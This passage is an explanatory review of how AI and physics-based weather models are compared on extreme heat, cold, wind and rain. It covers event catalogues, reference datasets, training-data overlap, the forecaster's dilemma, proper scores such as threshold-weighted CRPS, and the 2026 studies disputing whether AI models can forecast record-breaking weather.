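| Heavy rain | Daily total in the top 5% and at least 10 mm, for at least 3 days over at least 300 grid cells | 275 | 1,925 |
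| Tropical cyclone | Winds of at least 34 knots (63 km/h) at the last six-hourly position before land | 125 | 1,452 |

A task is a forecast of one event at one lead time. Each heat, cold or rain event has seven tasks, with lead times from one to seven days, and each cyclone has between one and twenty. There are 6,317 tasks in total.

The scoring time is also fixed, so nobody can choose an hour that suits a particular model. For heat, cold and rain, it is midnight UTC on the second day of the event. The weather may not be extreme at that hour, which is late afternoon in Los Angeles and 5:30 a.m. in Delhi.

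Rules like these protect against a bias that is hard to see in a hand-picked list. Someone who gathers cases from news and research papers may end up with events known for very good or very bad forecasts, even without looking at any scores. A rule also includes events that nobody wrote about, and anyone can reapply it when another year of data arrives.

But a rule finds unusual weather, which isn't always harmful. The heat rule has no minimum temperature, so a mild week in a Winnipeg January could qualify as extreme heat. It also requires an event to cover at least 1,600 grid cells, which is about 1.2 million square kilometres at the equator and about half that at 60° latitude. A heat wave confined to Bangladesh or Britain could therefore never enter the catalogue, however many people it killed. This is a serious weakness for impact-based verification. EWB's hand-picked cases are better for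 this purpose because people noticed them for the damage they did.

*ExEBench* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods. It takes its 55 heat waves and 9 cold waves from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and selects its 1,092 extreme rain events with a threshold. EM-DAT lists the country and dates, so ExEBench treats the whole country as the affected area, which is crude for a heat wave in one small part of India. ExEBench also has a different purpose, which is to test whether general-purpose models can adapt to new tasks, including mapping burnt land and flooded streets from satellite images, and it supplies training data for each task.

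*HR-Extreme* (2024) covers 17 types of extreme weather, including hail and tornadoes, on a 3 km grid, which is fine enough to show storms that global models blur. It is limited to the mainland United States, and its data come from NOAA's regional physics-based model. *UniExtreme* (2025) explains that *HR-Extreme* combines the Storm Events Database with clusters of nearby storm reports and extreme temperatures that people checked by hand. Clustering removes isolated reports that may be mistakes, but it could remove a real tornado that only one person reported. *HR-Extreme* stops at 2020, and *UniExtreme* extends it to 2024.

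### Fame, missing reports and small numbers

Whether a storm becomes news depends partly on whether it hits a place with many people, expensive buildings and reporters, and EWB's builders could only choose from events that left some record. All 115 severe thunderstorm days, more than a third of EWB's cases, come from three rich countries, the United States, Canada and Australia, because those are the countries for which the team could get reports. The category has no cases from Bangladesh or Argentina, though both are known for violent thunderstorms.

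Another reason heat is easy to miss is that its victims mostly die at home or in hospital, so the toll becomes visible only when someone compares death records with those from a normal summer. Many poor countries don't have complete death records. Choosing events by applying a rule to global weather data avoids this problem, but weather stations are also sparse in many of those countries, so the reconstruction of their weather is less certain.

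A model that does well in EWB has therefore done well mainly on events that the English-speaking world and the big weather centres noticed. The ranking might not hold in West Africa, and an average over all the cases can't be used to check.

McGovern aimed for more than 30 cases in each category, but severe cold has only 14, few enough that luck could decide a ranking. If two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of beating the other on any one case, one of them will still win at least 10 of the 14 cold spells about 18% of the time. With 98 cyclones, the chance of an equally lopsided result is below one in ten thousand. EWB's regional results use even smaller samples.

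Counting forecasts or grid cells as separate evidence overstates the sample size. The 6,317 tasks in ExtremePhysBench are repeated forecasts of 820 events, and a model that forecasts a heat wave badly five days ahead has probably forecast it badly six days ahead too. Wang and colleagues therefore resample whole events rather than single tasks when they estimate the uncertainty of a difference between models.

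### What to treat as the truth

After choosing the events, the tester needs a record of what happened, and for temperature the obvious source is weather stations. EWB scores heat and cold against GHCNh, a global collection of hourly station readings, and uses ERA5 where there are too few stations. McGovern and colleagues mention one earlier benchmark, WeatherReal (2024), that also uses quality-controlled station data from around the world. Station data have faults: sensors break or are badly placed, records have gaps, and station owners correct their data in different ways. A station also measures one point, while a global model predicts an average over hundreds of square kilometres. If the station sits in a cold valley, a perfect forecast for the grid cell will look too warm.

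No instrument network records every hailstone or tornado. EWB's storm reports come from NOAA's Storm Prediction Center in the United States and from research projects on hail and tornadoes in Canada. A missing report doesn't mean there was no storm. The team assumes that Americans report nearly all tornadoes, but expects many to go unreported in thinly populated parts of Canada and Australia. A correct forecast of hail over an empty stretch of Queensland may therefore count as a false alarm.

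Cyclone positions come from IBTrACS, which merges the tracks that weather agencies produce after each storm. It gives a position every three hours, plus the landfall. The positions are usually much more certain than the wind speeds. In most oceans aircraft rarely fly into storms, so agencies estimate the peak wind from satellite images, and they don't all average it over the same length of time.

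Rain is the hardest to measure. Only the United States publishes quality-controlled radar data with nearly complete national coverage, so any global test needs satellites. IMERG, the satellite product Wang and colleagues use to find rain events, estimates rainfall for most of the world on a grid of about 10 km. But satellites infer rain from cloud and microwave signals rather than measuring it directly, and Wang's team replaced missing values with zero, so a gap in the data looks like a dry day. McGovern's team decided against scoring rain in the first release. They score atmospheric rivers by the amount of water vapour carried, calculated from ERA5.

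Many testers use ERA5 because it has no gaps. It supplies temperature, wind and humidity at every height, everywhere, on the same grid as most AI models. Wang and colleagues need this coverage to check how these quantities fit together in three dimensions, but they acknowledge that ERA5's grid is too coarse for the core and peak winds of a cyclone. Their cyclone scores therefore measure agreement with ERA5's version of the storm, which is weaker than the real one. McGovern argues more generally that models that use only ERA5 are not estimating an event's true intensity.

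### The ranking can depend on the reference

A second problem with ERA5 is that AI models trained on it share its biases. HRES forecasts start from ECMWF's operational analysis, which uses a newer version of the physics-based model on a much finer grid. Temperatures in the two datasets can differ by a degree or more.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They scored the same two-day forecasts of land temperature for 2020 against both ERA5 and the operational analysis. They then did the same for record heat only, meaning places and times where the ERA5 temperature exceeded its own 1979–2019 record for the month. The table shows the RMSE in °C.

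| Model | All cases, against ERA5 | All cases, against ECMWF's analysis | Record heat, against ERA5 | Record heat, against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.60 | **0.96** | 2.27 | **0.87** |
| GraphCast | **0.98** | 1.36 | **1.42** | **1.40** among AI models |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES is by far the worst of the four models at forecasting record heat when scored against ERA5 and by far the best when scored against ECMWF's analysis, although the forecasts and selected events are the same in both columns. The reversal also appears for cold records, and for heat it remains when the comparison includes only cases where both HRES and the AI model predicted a record.

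If ERA5 has 40 °C for a city and the operational analysis has 41 °C, a forecast of 40.2 °C scores better than one of 40.9 °C against ERA5 but worse against the operational analysis. Each type of model does best against the dataset it started from, so the choice of reference may determine which model scores best.

For record winds in 2020, HRES had a smaller error than all three AI models whichever dataset the team used, so this result deserves more trust than any of the temperature rankings.

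The choice of reference dataset can also determine whether an event is counted. ERA5 contains 7,754 cases of record heat over land in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately. The operational analysis contains 4,102 using the same thresholds, and only 2,548 cases appear in both. The March 2022 heat wave in India and Pakistan stands out in ERA5 but is weak in the operational analysis, which tends to be cooler over tropical land. A catalogue based on the operational analysis might have left out this heat wave, one of the best-known disasters of that year.

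Other tests also show that scores depend on the reference data. When Wang and colleagues rescored NOAA's physics-based model against its own analysis instead of ERA5, its overall score rose from 26.8 to 30.3 out of 100, though it stayed below all six AI models. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that temperature errors near the ground in parts of the Arctic were about 30% larger in version 2 of AIFS than in the previous version when they scored each against its own starting analysis. The drop in performance was less evident against observations. Much of the apparent drop came from a change in how ECMWF's physics-based model treats snow on sea ice, which changed the analysis used as the reference.

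Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that the disagreement doesn't show which dataset is closer to the real atmosphere. They recommend scoring all models against the same reference, repeating the comparison with another one, and using station measurements as an independent check. They also want testers to state which dataset they used to set the threshold, which to select the events and which to measure the error. EWB's heat and cold scores benefit from an independent check because they use station measurements. Its atmospheric river scores lack that check, since they compare models trained on ERA5 with ERA5.

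### Weather the model has already seen

A model can also have an advantage if the test event was in its training data. McGovern and colleagues chose 2020 to 2024 because developers often left those years out of training. They concede that some recent models are trained on all of ERA5, but argue that holding out five years is worth the effort to have a common test.

Two of the four AI models they tested had already trained on data from some of those years. ECMWF trained AIFS-Single 1.0 on data up to 2022. EWB uses the "operational" version of GraphCast, which Google DeepMind fine-tuned on ECMWF data up to 2021. The table lists these models and two newer ones. The dates for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2, which uses the SFNO design, come from Wang and colleagues' list of released versions.

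| Model | Last year of training data | EWB years in training |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet v2 (SFNO) | 2015 | None |
| Pangu-Weather | 2017 | None |
| GraphCast, operational version | 2021 | 2020–2021 |
| WeatherNext 2, version in the public 2022 archive | 2021 | 2020–2021 |
| AIFS-Single 1.0 | 2022 | 2020–2022 |
| AIFS ensemble, version 2 | 2024 | All five |

This affects one of EWB's most striking results. In the Pacific Northwest heat wave of June 2021, AIFS was the only AI model to beat HRES on the event's highest temperature at every lead time. But AIFS had trained on data from that month. If it trained on snapshots six hours apart, and its training run was like that of its successor, version 1.1 (260,000 batches of 16 examples), each snapshot of the heat wave would have appeared about 65 times. That doesn't prove AIFS memorised the event. GraphCast had trained on the same summer and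 did not match its result, and learning six-hour steps is very different from memorising a ten-day forecast. Still, the result is not good evidence that AIFS can predict a heat wave unlike any in its training data.

Developers have a good reason to train on recent years. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, compared training setups and found that extra data contributed more than any other change to the model's gains in the upper atmosphere. ECMWF likewise reports that forecasts improve when training includes more recent analyses, and it used analyses from 2018 to 2024 in the final stage of training its current AIFS ensemble. A weather service that withheld five recent years from its operational model's training to suit a benchmark would give the public worse forecasts.

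One option is to use only events after the last training year of every model in the comparison. Wang and colleagues start in 2022 for this reason, and chose a version of FengWu that had not trained on later data. Training years can be hard to confirm. For FourCastNet 3, they found that the paper and the published model description give different years, and that the paper itself is inconsistent. This option also leaves fewer events as models train on more recent data. A fair test of the current AIFS ensemble on their catalogue could use only the 199 events from 2025, of which 19 are cold spells.

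A developer can instead train a second copy without the test years. AIFS takes about three days to train on a supercomputer, so this is feasible for a large centre, but the copy is not the model that forecasters use and will probably be somewhat worse. Where retraining isn't possible, a tester can report results for seen and unseen years separately and compare the model's lead over HRES in each. HRES is scored on the same events as the model and wasn't trained on either set of years, so a much smaller lead in the unseen years would be a warning sign, provided there are enough events for a reliable comparison.

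The cleanest evidence comes from forecasts that a model issued before the event. Van Velthoven and colleagues had trouble finding even one year with available ensemble forecasts from several AI models that had not trained on that year. They ask developers to publish archives of their forecasts along with the training dates. With such archives, a tester could use a fixed rule to select events at the end of each year and score the forecasts for them.

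## Scoring extremes without rewarding exaggeration

Scoring models on a list of disasters can rank a bad model first, even if the list is well chosen and the observations are good. Every case on the list ended in extreme weather, so a model that predicts extreme weather every day will score well, and its false alarms on quiet days won't count against it. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma. A benchmark can reduce it by adding ordinary days, or avoid it by scoring every day with a formula that doesn't reward exaggeration. In 2026 researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether AI models can forecast record-breaking weather, and much of their disagreement comes from how they scored the records.

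### How a bad forecast can win

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) begins with how the public judges forecasters. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter because they had not warned of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, though a higher court later acquitted them. In both cases people judged the forecasts only after a catastrophe, which makes always predicting one a good strategy.

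Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulated quantity $Y$, which can stand for a day's temperature measured in standard deviations from normal:

$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \mu \sim N(0, \tfrac{1}{3}), \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \tfrac{2}{3})$$

Here $\mu$ is the part that a forecaster can know in advance and $\varepsilon$ is the part due to chance. The perfect forecaster predicts $\mu$, the lazy one predicts normal weather every day, and the "extremist" always predicts $\mu + 2.5$.

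| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.67** | 2.12 |
| Always normal | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | **1.61** |

Over all cases, the extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but on the hottest 5% of cases the extremist's error is lower. The ranking also reverses under mean absolute error.

The hottest days are mostly days when chance pushed the temperature above what the forecaster could have predicted. When the outcome is $y$, the perfect forecast averages only $y/3$. On a day two standard deviations above normal, it is therefore 1.33 standard deviations too low on average, while the extremist's forecast is 1.17 too high and so slightly closer.

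The example reflects a general result. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that a forecast equal to the true average of the possible outcomes will be too low on average over any set of cases chosen because the outcome exceeded a threshold. For a given forecast, raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem. When the perfect forecaster predicts at least 2, its forecasts match the outcomes on average, while the extremist's forecasts of at least 2 are on average 2.5 too high. But two models rarely predict extremes on the same days, so each would be scored on a different set of days.

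### Adding ordinary days

McGovern and colleagues address this dilemma by adding "marginal events" to Extreme Weather Bench (EWB). For temperature, they define these events using the same climatology that defines the extremes. An EWB heat wave needs at least three days above the 85th percentile for the place and time of year. A marginal temperature event is a region of more than 200,000 km² where the temperature stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles for at least five days. A program searches ERA5 for these regions, excluding Antarctica, where the data has known problems. The program found so many regions that the team used a random sample.

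Thunderstorms needed a different rule because somebody in the United States reports severe weather nearly every day from March to September, and a completely clear day would be too easy a test. The team chose marginal days in the United States and Canada, with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports, ignoring reports of wind. It scores these days over an area that includes much of the American Midwest and Canada's southern border, where most of the storms occur. The team chose no marginal days for Australia because so many storms there go unreported.

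A model that predicts too much heat everywhere, or storms every afternoon, will do badly on these days. The next two sections give the results. But marginal events reduce the reward for exaggeration without removing it, as the simulated example shows. Suppose a forecaster takes the perfect forecast and adds a constant $b$. On the hottest 5% of days the perfect forecast is 1.375 too low on average, so the adjustment changes the mean squared error by $b^2 - 2.75b$. On ordinary days near the middle of the range, where the errors average zero, it adds $b^2$. If extremes make up a share $p$ of the benchmark, the overall change is

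$$p\,(b^2 - 2.75b) + (1-p)\,b^2 = b^2 - 2.75\,p\,b$$

This is lowest at $b = 1.375p$. The best strategy is therefore to exaggerate by about 1.4 standard deviations when only extremes are scored, and still by about 0.7 when extreme and ordinary days are scored in equal numbers.

The incentive to exaggerate remains because the benchmark also selects its ordinary days by their outcome. A spell of fierce heat that ends after two days counts as neither a heat wave nor an ordinary day, so the benchmark omits it, even though a model is likely to raise a false alarm in such weather. If a model added 3 °C only when it already predicted a hot spell, it would gain on the heat waves it had underpredicted and lose very little on the ordinary days, when it would seldom predict one. Scoring a full year of forecasts would expose this, and McGovern and colleagues note that WeatherBench 2 deals with the dilemma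 this way.

EWB also reports the two sets of scores separately and has no rule for combining them. If one model is half a degree better on heat waves and half a degree worse on marginal days, the reader has to decide which matters more. EWB includes no marginal events for atmospheric rivers or tropical cyclones, so it doesn't penalise a model for forecasting the landfall of a cyclone that never formed.

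### Scores that reward an honest probability

Forecasts in the form of probabilities allow a more complete solution. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Writing $S(F, Y)$ for the penalty when the forecast is $F$ and the outcome is $Y$, and $G$ for what the forecaster believes, a proper score satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_G\, S(G, Y) \le \mathbb{E}_G\, S(F, Y)$$

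for every alternative forecast $F$. The simplest example is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of flooding and says so expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Announcing 80% to be on the safe side raises the expected penalty to 0.46.

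A proper score discourages exaggeration only if the tester also counts the days without floods. If only days with floods count, the penalty is always $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a flood. The score is then no longer proper, because the best strategy is to forecast 100% every day.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score from one event to a whole range of values. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be $z$ or lower, and $y$ is the observed temperature, then

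$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2 \, dz$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 when the observed temperature is at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. An equivalent form is easier to calculate for an ensemble:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

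$X$ and $X'$ are members drawn independently at random from the ensemble. The first term is their average distance from the observation. The second rewards spread, so an ensemble isn't penalized for representing its uncertainty. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

### Counting only the dangerous temperatures

The ordinary CRPS gives as much weight to a cool day as to a deadly one. The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps only the part of the integral above a chosen threshold $t$:

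$$\text{twCRPS}_t(F, y) = \int_{t}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2 \, dz$$

To calculate the threshold-weighted CRPS, the tester replaces every value below $t$ with $t$, in both the forecast and the observation, and then computes the ordinary CRPS. With this clipping, $v(z) = \max(z, t)$, cool ensemble members still count towards the forecast probability of not exceeding the threshold, and cool days are still scored.

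With a threshold of 40 °C, a three-member ensemble whose spread reflects its real uncertainty might forecast 38, 41 and 43 °C. Clipping raises the 38 to 40 and leaves the other two values unchanged. If the day reaches 43 °C, the members' average distance from the observation is (3 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.67. Subtracting half the average distance between members, which is 0.67, gives a score of 1.0, where lower is better. An ensemble that exaggerates the heat by placing all three members at 43 °C would score a perfect 0 on the same day.

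On a day that reaches only 37 °C, the observation also becomes 40. The honest ensemble scores (0 + 1 + 3)/3 − 0.67 = 0.67 and the exaggerating one scores 3. The table compares these two forecasts with two others over ten days, of which one reaches 43 °C and nine reach 37 °C.

| Forecast issued every day | The 43 °C day | Each 37 °C day | Ten-day total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 38, 41 and 43 °C | 1.0 | 0.67 | 7 |
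| Exaggerating: 43 °C three times | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| Never above 40 °C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 10% chance of 43 °C, otherwise 40 °C or below | 2.43 | 0.03 | 2.7 |

The exaggerating ensemble would rank first in a test on the hot day alone, but it is by far the worst over all ten days. The honest ensemble isn't the best either, because it gives a two-in-three chance of passing 40 °C every day, even though that happens on only one day in ten. The forecast whose probability matches the actual frequency scores best of the four.

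Published results often use a "fair" version of the formula, which corrects for the number of members so that larger ensembles don't automatically score better. With only three members the correction is large, and the honest ensemble would score 0.67 and 0.33 instead of 1.0 and 0.67.

The tester has to choose the threshold without looking at the outcome, for example by using the local record up to the previous year. Raising the threshold leaves less of the integral to count, so the score can fall even if the forecasts haven't improved. Researchers therefore report the percentage improvement over a baseline at the same threshold. Because all values below the threshold count alike, testers still need the ordinary CRPS to judge the rest of the forecast.

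Threshold weighting is less useful for forecasts that give a single value than for those that give probabilities. For a single value, the score is the absolute difference between the forecast and the observation, after any value below the threshold is raised to it. Forecasting the median minimizes the expected score. A model optimized for this score should therefore predict more than 40 °C only when the chance of exceeding 40 °C is above 50%, which doesn't help a hospital that would prepare at a 10% chance.

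### When a 5% chance should mean 5%

One ensemble can score better than another and still give misleading probabilities for extremes. Statisticians check this with tail calibration, which has two conditions. The first is that extremes happen as often as the forecasts imply:

$$P(Y \ge t) = \mathbb{E}[1 - F(t)]$$

If an ensemble gives a 1% chance of a record in each of 10,000 cases, about 100 records should follow. The second condition concerns how far the weather goes beyond the threshold. Among the cases that pass it, the observations should fall evenly across the forecast distribution for values above $t$,

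$$F_t(y) = \frac{F(y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

so that half of them exceed its median and one in ten exceeds its 90th percentile.

A model can easily match the global number of heat records by accident. If it predicts twice as many as occur in Africa and too few in Asia, the errors can cancel, so the global count looks right even though the forecast is unreliable in both regions.

### Opposite answers about record-breaking weather

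Record-breaking weather is a severe test for a neural network because its training data contain no examples that extreme. A physics-based model uses the same equations whether or not a record is broken. In an early comparison in 2024, Olivetti and Messori tested Pangu-Weather and GraphCast against HRES on extreme cases and found no significant drawbacks in the AI models.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke a heat, cold or wind record. They took the records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, with a separate record for each grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. Over all weather, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than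 the physics-based model HRES at most lead times, and GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all did better on wind. In the record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time.

The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as though each model had a soft upper limit. Zhang's team took this as strong evidence of "a structural extrapolation problem". Sebastian Engelke, a member of the team, told the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

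The team's main comparison scored HRES against ECMWF's analysis but the AI models against ERA5, so they repeated it with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to ECMWF's data, scoring everything against the analysis. To address the forecaster's dilemma, they also selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record. HRES outperformed the AI models in both checks.

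### An average against a single run

Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison had not been like for like. Training on squared error pulls AI forecasts toward an average, while HRES is a single run of a physical model, which may overshoot an extreme, hit it or miss it. Scoring only the cases where a record was observed favours the single run, whichever model is better.

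HRES and ECMWF's ensemble come from the same physics-based system, but on record-breaking days HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases, and its error was much smaller. This is good evidence that an ensemble average looks worse on records even when both forecasts use the same physics.

The linear growth in the AI models' errors doesn't prove that their forecasts have an upper limit either. In Lerch and colleagues' example, the perfect forecast falls short by two-thirds of the observed departure from normal, so its error also grows linearly, although nothing limits what it can predict.

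Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Zhang and colleagues found that it was largest a day or two ahead, when the possible outcomes have hardly separated and forecasting their average should make little difference. Using two references probably explains part of the gap, since HRES's errors are especially small when measured against its own analysis.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to remove the effect of averaging by turning each single forecast into probabilities. For every place and lead time, they used the weather that followed forecasts of different sizes to fit a distribution to each forecast, requiring that a higher forecast never imply a lower chance of an extreme. This method does not penalize a model for always being 3 °C too cool, as long as its higher forecasts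 go with hotter days.

These distributions were scored on all cases with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using forecasts for 2020 and ERA5 as the reference. GraphCast beat HRES on every type of monthly record tested, for temperature, wind, pressure and rain, at every lead time from one to ten days. So although GraphCast's forecast values were too mild, they contained more information about coming records than those of HRES.

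The score measures potential performance, because Biegert's team fitted the distributions to the same forecasts that they scored, which no forecaster could do in advance. When the fit uses only earlier years, the method assigns zero probability to anything more extreme than the weather in those years. It then can't predict a record, and every model gets the same score.

Members of the two camps have since worked together on a parallel study of records in 2022, which Biegert and colleagues describe and Zhang co-authored. The study started HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora from the same analysis and scored them against it. HRES did best when the models were judged only on observed records. With the recalibrated scores, it was still best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models lost points mainly for missed records, and HRES mainly for false alarms.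 Most of the change in ranking came from forecasts that were systematically too high or too low, and less from any difference in how well the models distinguished dangerous days from ordinary ones.

### Heat records with full ensembles

Comparing ensembles avoids the problem of what a single number represents. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely publish raw output. They used 2022 forecasts over land, up to five days ahead, with ECMWF's analysis as the reference, and kept every case, whether or not it broke the 1979–2017 record. The table gives results for heat records, with the Brier scores and the last column for forecasts three days ahead.

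| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF's | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

In two cases out of five, no member of ECMWF's raw ensemble forecast a temperature as high as the record that followed. One case was in London on 19 July 2022, when all 50 members were too cool both 36 and 12 hours ahead. WeatherGen gave a substantial chance of temperatures close to the one observed.

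The share of records above every member is easy to understand, but it counts only records that occurred, so exaggerated forecasts improve it. The corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble does best on this measure, partly because it predicts too many records. The Brier score and the last column both penalize this. Only the two AI ensembles do well in all three columns.

The result is weaker when the forecasts are scored against a different reference. Against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC, while the AI ensembles scored better at noon. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, WeatherNext 2 still led by 10% for forecasts three days ahead and by 19% for those three and a half days ahead. But forecasts for whole grid cells still miss many local peaks. About half of the station records were hotter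 than every member of the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every member of ECMWF's.

The study covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid. It is also not a strict test of extrapolation for WeatherNext 2, because that model's training data ran to 2021 and may include temperatures above some of the 1979–2017 records.

### Cold, wind and the most extreme records

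Van Velthoven and colleagues closed that gap by counting only weather in 2022 that went beyond the 1979–2021 record. They tested four AI ensembles against ECMWF's, two to ten days ahead, on a coarser 1.5-degree grid. The four were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast.

With ERA5 as the reference, all four did better than ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold. At a lead time of two days, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. At ten days, the gains were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

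The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. At ten days, only ArchesWeatherGen kept an advantage in both the threshold-weighted CRPS and the Brier score for winds that exceeded the record by at least two standard deviations of the month's highest wind across years. WeatherNext 2 predicted such winds more than five times as often as they happened.

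For heat, the AI ensembles' lead grew with the threshold, reaching 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. This is weak evidence that AI models can extrapolate, because only 28 cases, counting grid cells and times separately, were that extreme, and most of the gain came from cases in which no such record occurred. ECMWF's ensemble predicted these extreme heat records eight times too often, so the AI ensembles scored better largely by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 extreme cases, the full forecast distribution from WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 18% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble.

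Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill because it spares cities from opening cooling centres unnecessarily, but it is different from forecasting an unprecedented heat wave. The evidence of skill at forecasting unprecedented events is stronger for cold. On the cold spells that went equally far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 had about half the threshold-weighted error of ECMWF's ensemble.

Part of the AI advantage on heat may also come from the reference data, since ERA5 supplied both the records and the observations. When scored against ECMWF's analysis instead, WeatherNext 2 still outperformed ECMWF's ensemble, but the other three models were generally worse than the ensemble at the record itself and in most cases overtook it only at more extreme thresholds.

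Together, the ensemble studies give good reason to reject the general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond past records, at least for temperature. They don't show that the models can forecast every kind of new weather. A local record may resemble conditions from elsewhere in a model's training data, and Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. Zhang's team is now also testing probabilistic AI models, according to Physics World.

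### Reading a single AI forecast

Many people still see only one number from one model. Zhang and colleagues found that on the day of a record, the number from a model such as GraphCast will usually be too mild, and for these people that practical finding holds despite the dispute over its cause. A flood manager or a hospital faces the same error whether it comes from averaging or a failure to extrapolate.

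Van Velthoven and colleagues counted how often each single forecast for 2020 went beyond the local record. They used the same 4.6 million combinations of place and time for every model.

| Model | Heat records predicted, 2 days ahead | Heat, 10 days ahead | Wind records predicted, 2 days ahead | Wind, 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 5,489 | 4,874 | 4,438 | 4,681 |
| GraphCast | 3,888 | 1,966 | 1,210 | 681 |
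| Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 4,100 | 1,344 | 1,452 |
| FuXi | 4,616 | 1,158 | 1,096 | 38 |

Wind records occurred 2,676 times according to ERA5 and 5,096 times according to ECMWF's analysis. FuXi predicted almost none of them ten days ahead. An average should look like this when a storm's timing and position are very uncertain, but a user who took the forecast literally would conclude that record winds would almost never occur.

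A GraphCast forecast of record wind is fairly strong evidence that a record will occur, but the lack of one is little evidence that the wind will stay below the record. Two days ahead, 62% of GraphCast's predictions of record wind were correct when checked against ERA5, compared with 25% for HRES, but GraphCast caught only 22% of the records, while HRES caught 43%. When the forecasts are checked against the analysis instead, both models' record predictions are correct more often, but GraphCast's share of the records caught falls to 13%.

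HRES's advantage on wind also depends on how the tester selects cases. When Van Velthoven's team looked only at cases where both HRES and an AI model predicted a record, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, and the results against the analysis were mixed. HRES is better at forecasting storms as strong as the real ones, but it also forecasts many strong storms that don't occur.

Someone with several years of past forecasts can correct for a model's overly mild forecasts. If the temperature has often passed 40 °C after the model predicted 37 °C, then a forecast of 37 °C is reason to start preparing. This works for extremes that have happened before, but there are no past cases to learn from when the weather is more extreme than anything in the archive. An ensemble is then the better guide, because some of its members can exceed the record even when their average does not.

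## Heat waves and severe cold

The number of deaths in a heat wave depends on the peak temperature, but also on how warm the nights stay, how long the heat lasts, how humid the air is and whether the power stays on. A forecast can get the peak temperature right and still mislead people about the other factors.

### How heat and cold do harm

People who cannot cool down overnight start the next day under strain. *Mortality risk associated with heatwave exposure* covers 17,552 deaths from 2016 to 2022 in one district of Chongqing, China. Heat waves defined by daily maximum temperature were associated with 6–13% higher odds of death, depending on the exact definition. The increase was 4–27% for heat waves defined by nightly minimum temperature and 8–32% for those that had to meet both criteria. According to the review *State‐of‐Art in Studying the Public Health Effects of Heat*, risk also builds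 up over consecutive hot days, and heat waves early in the summer are more dangerous.

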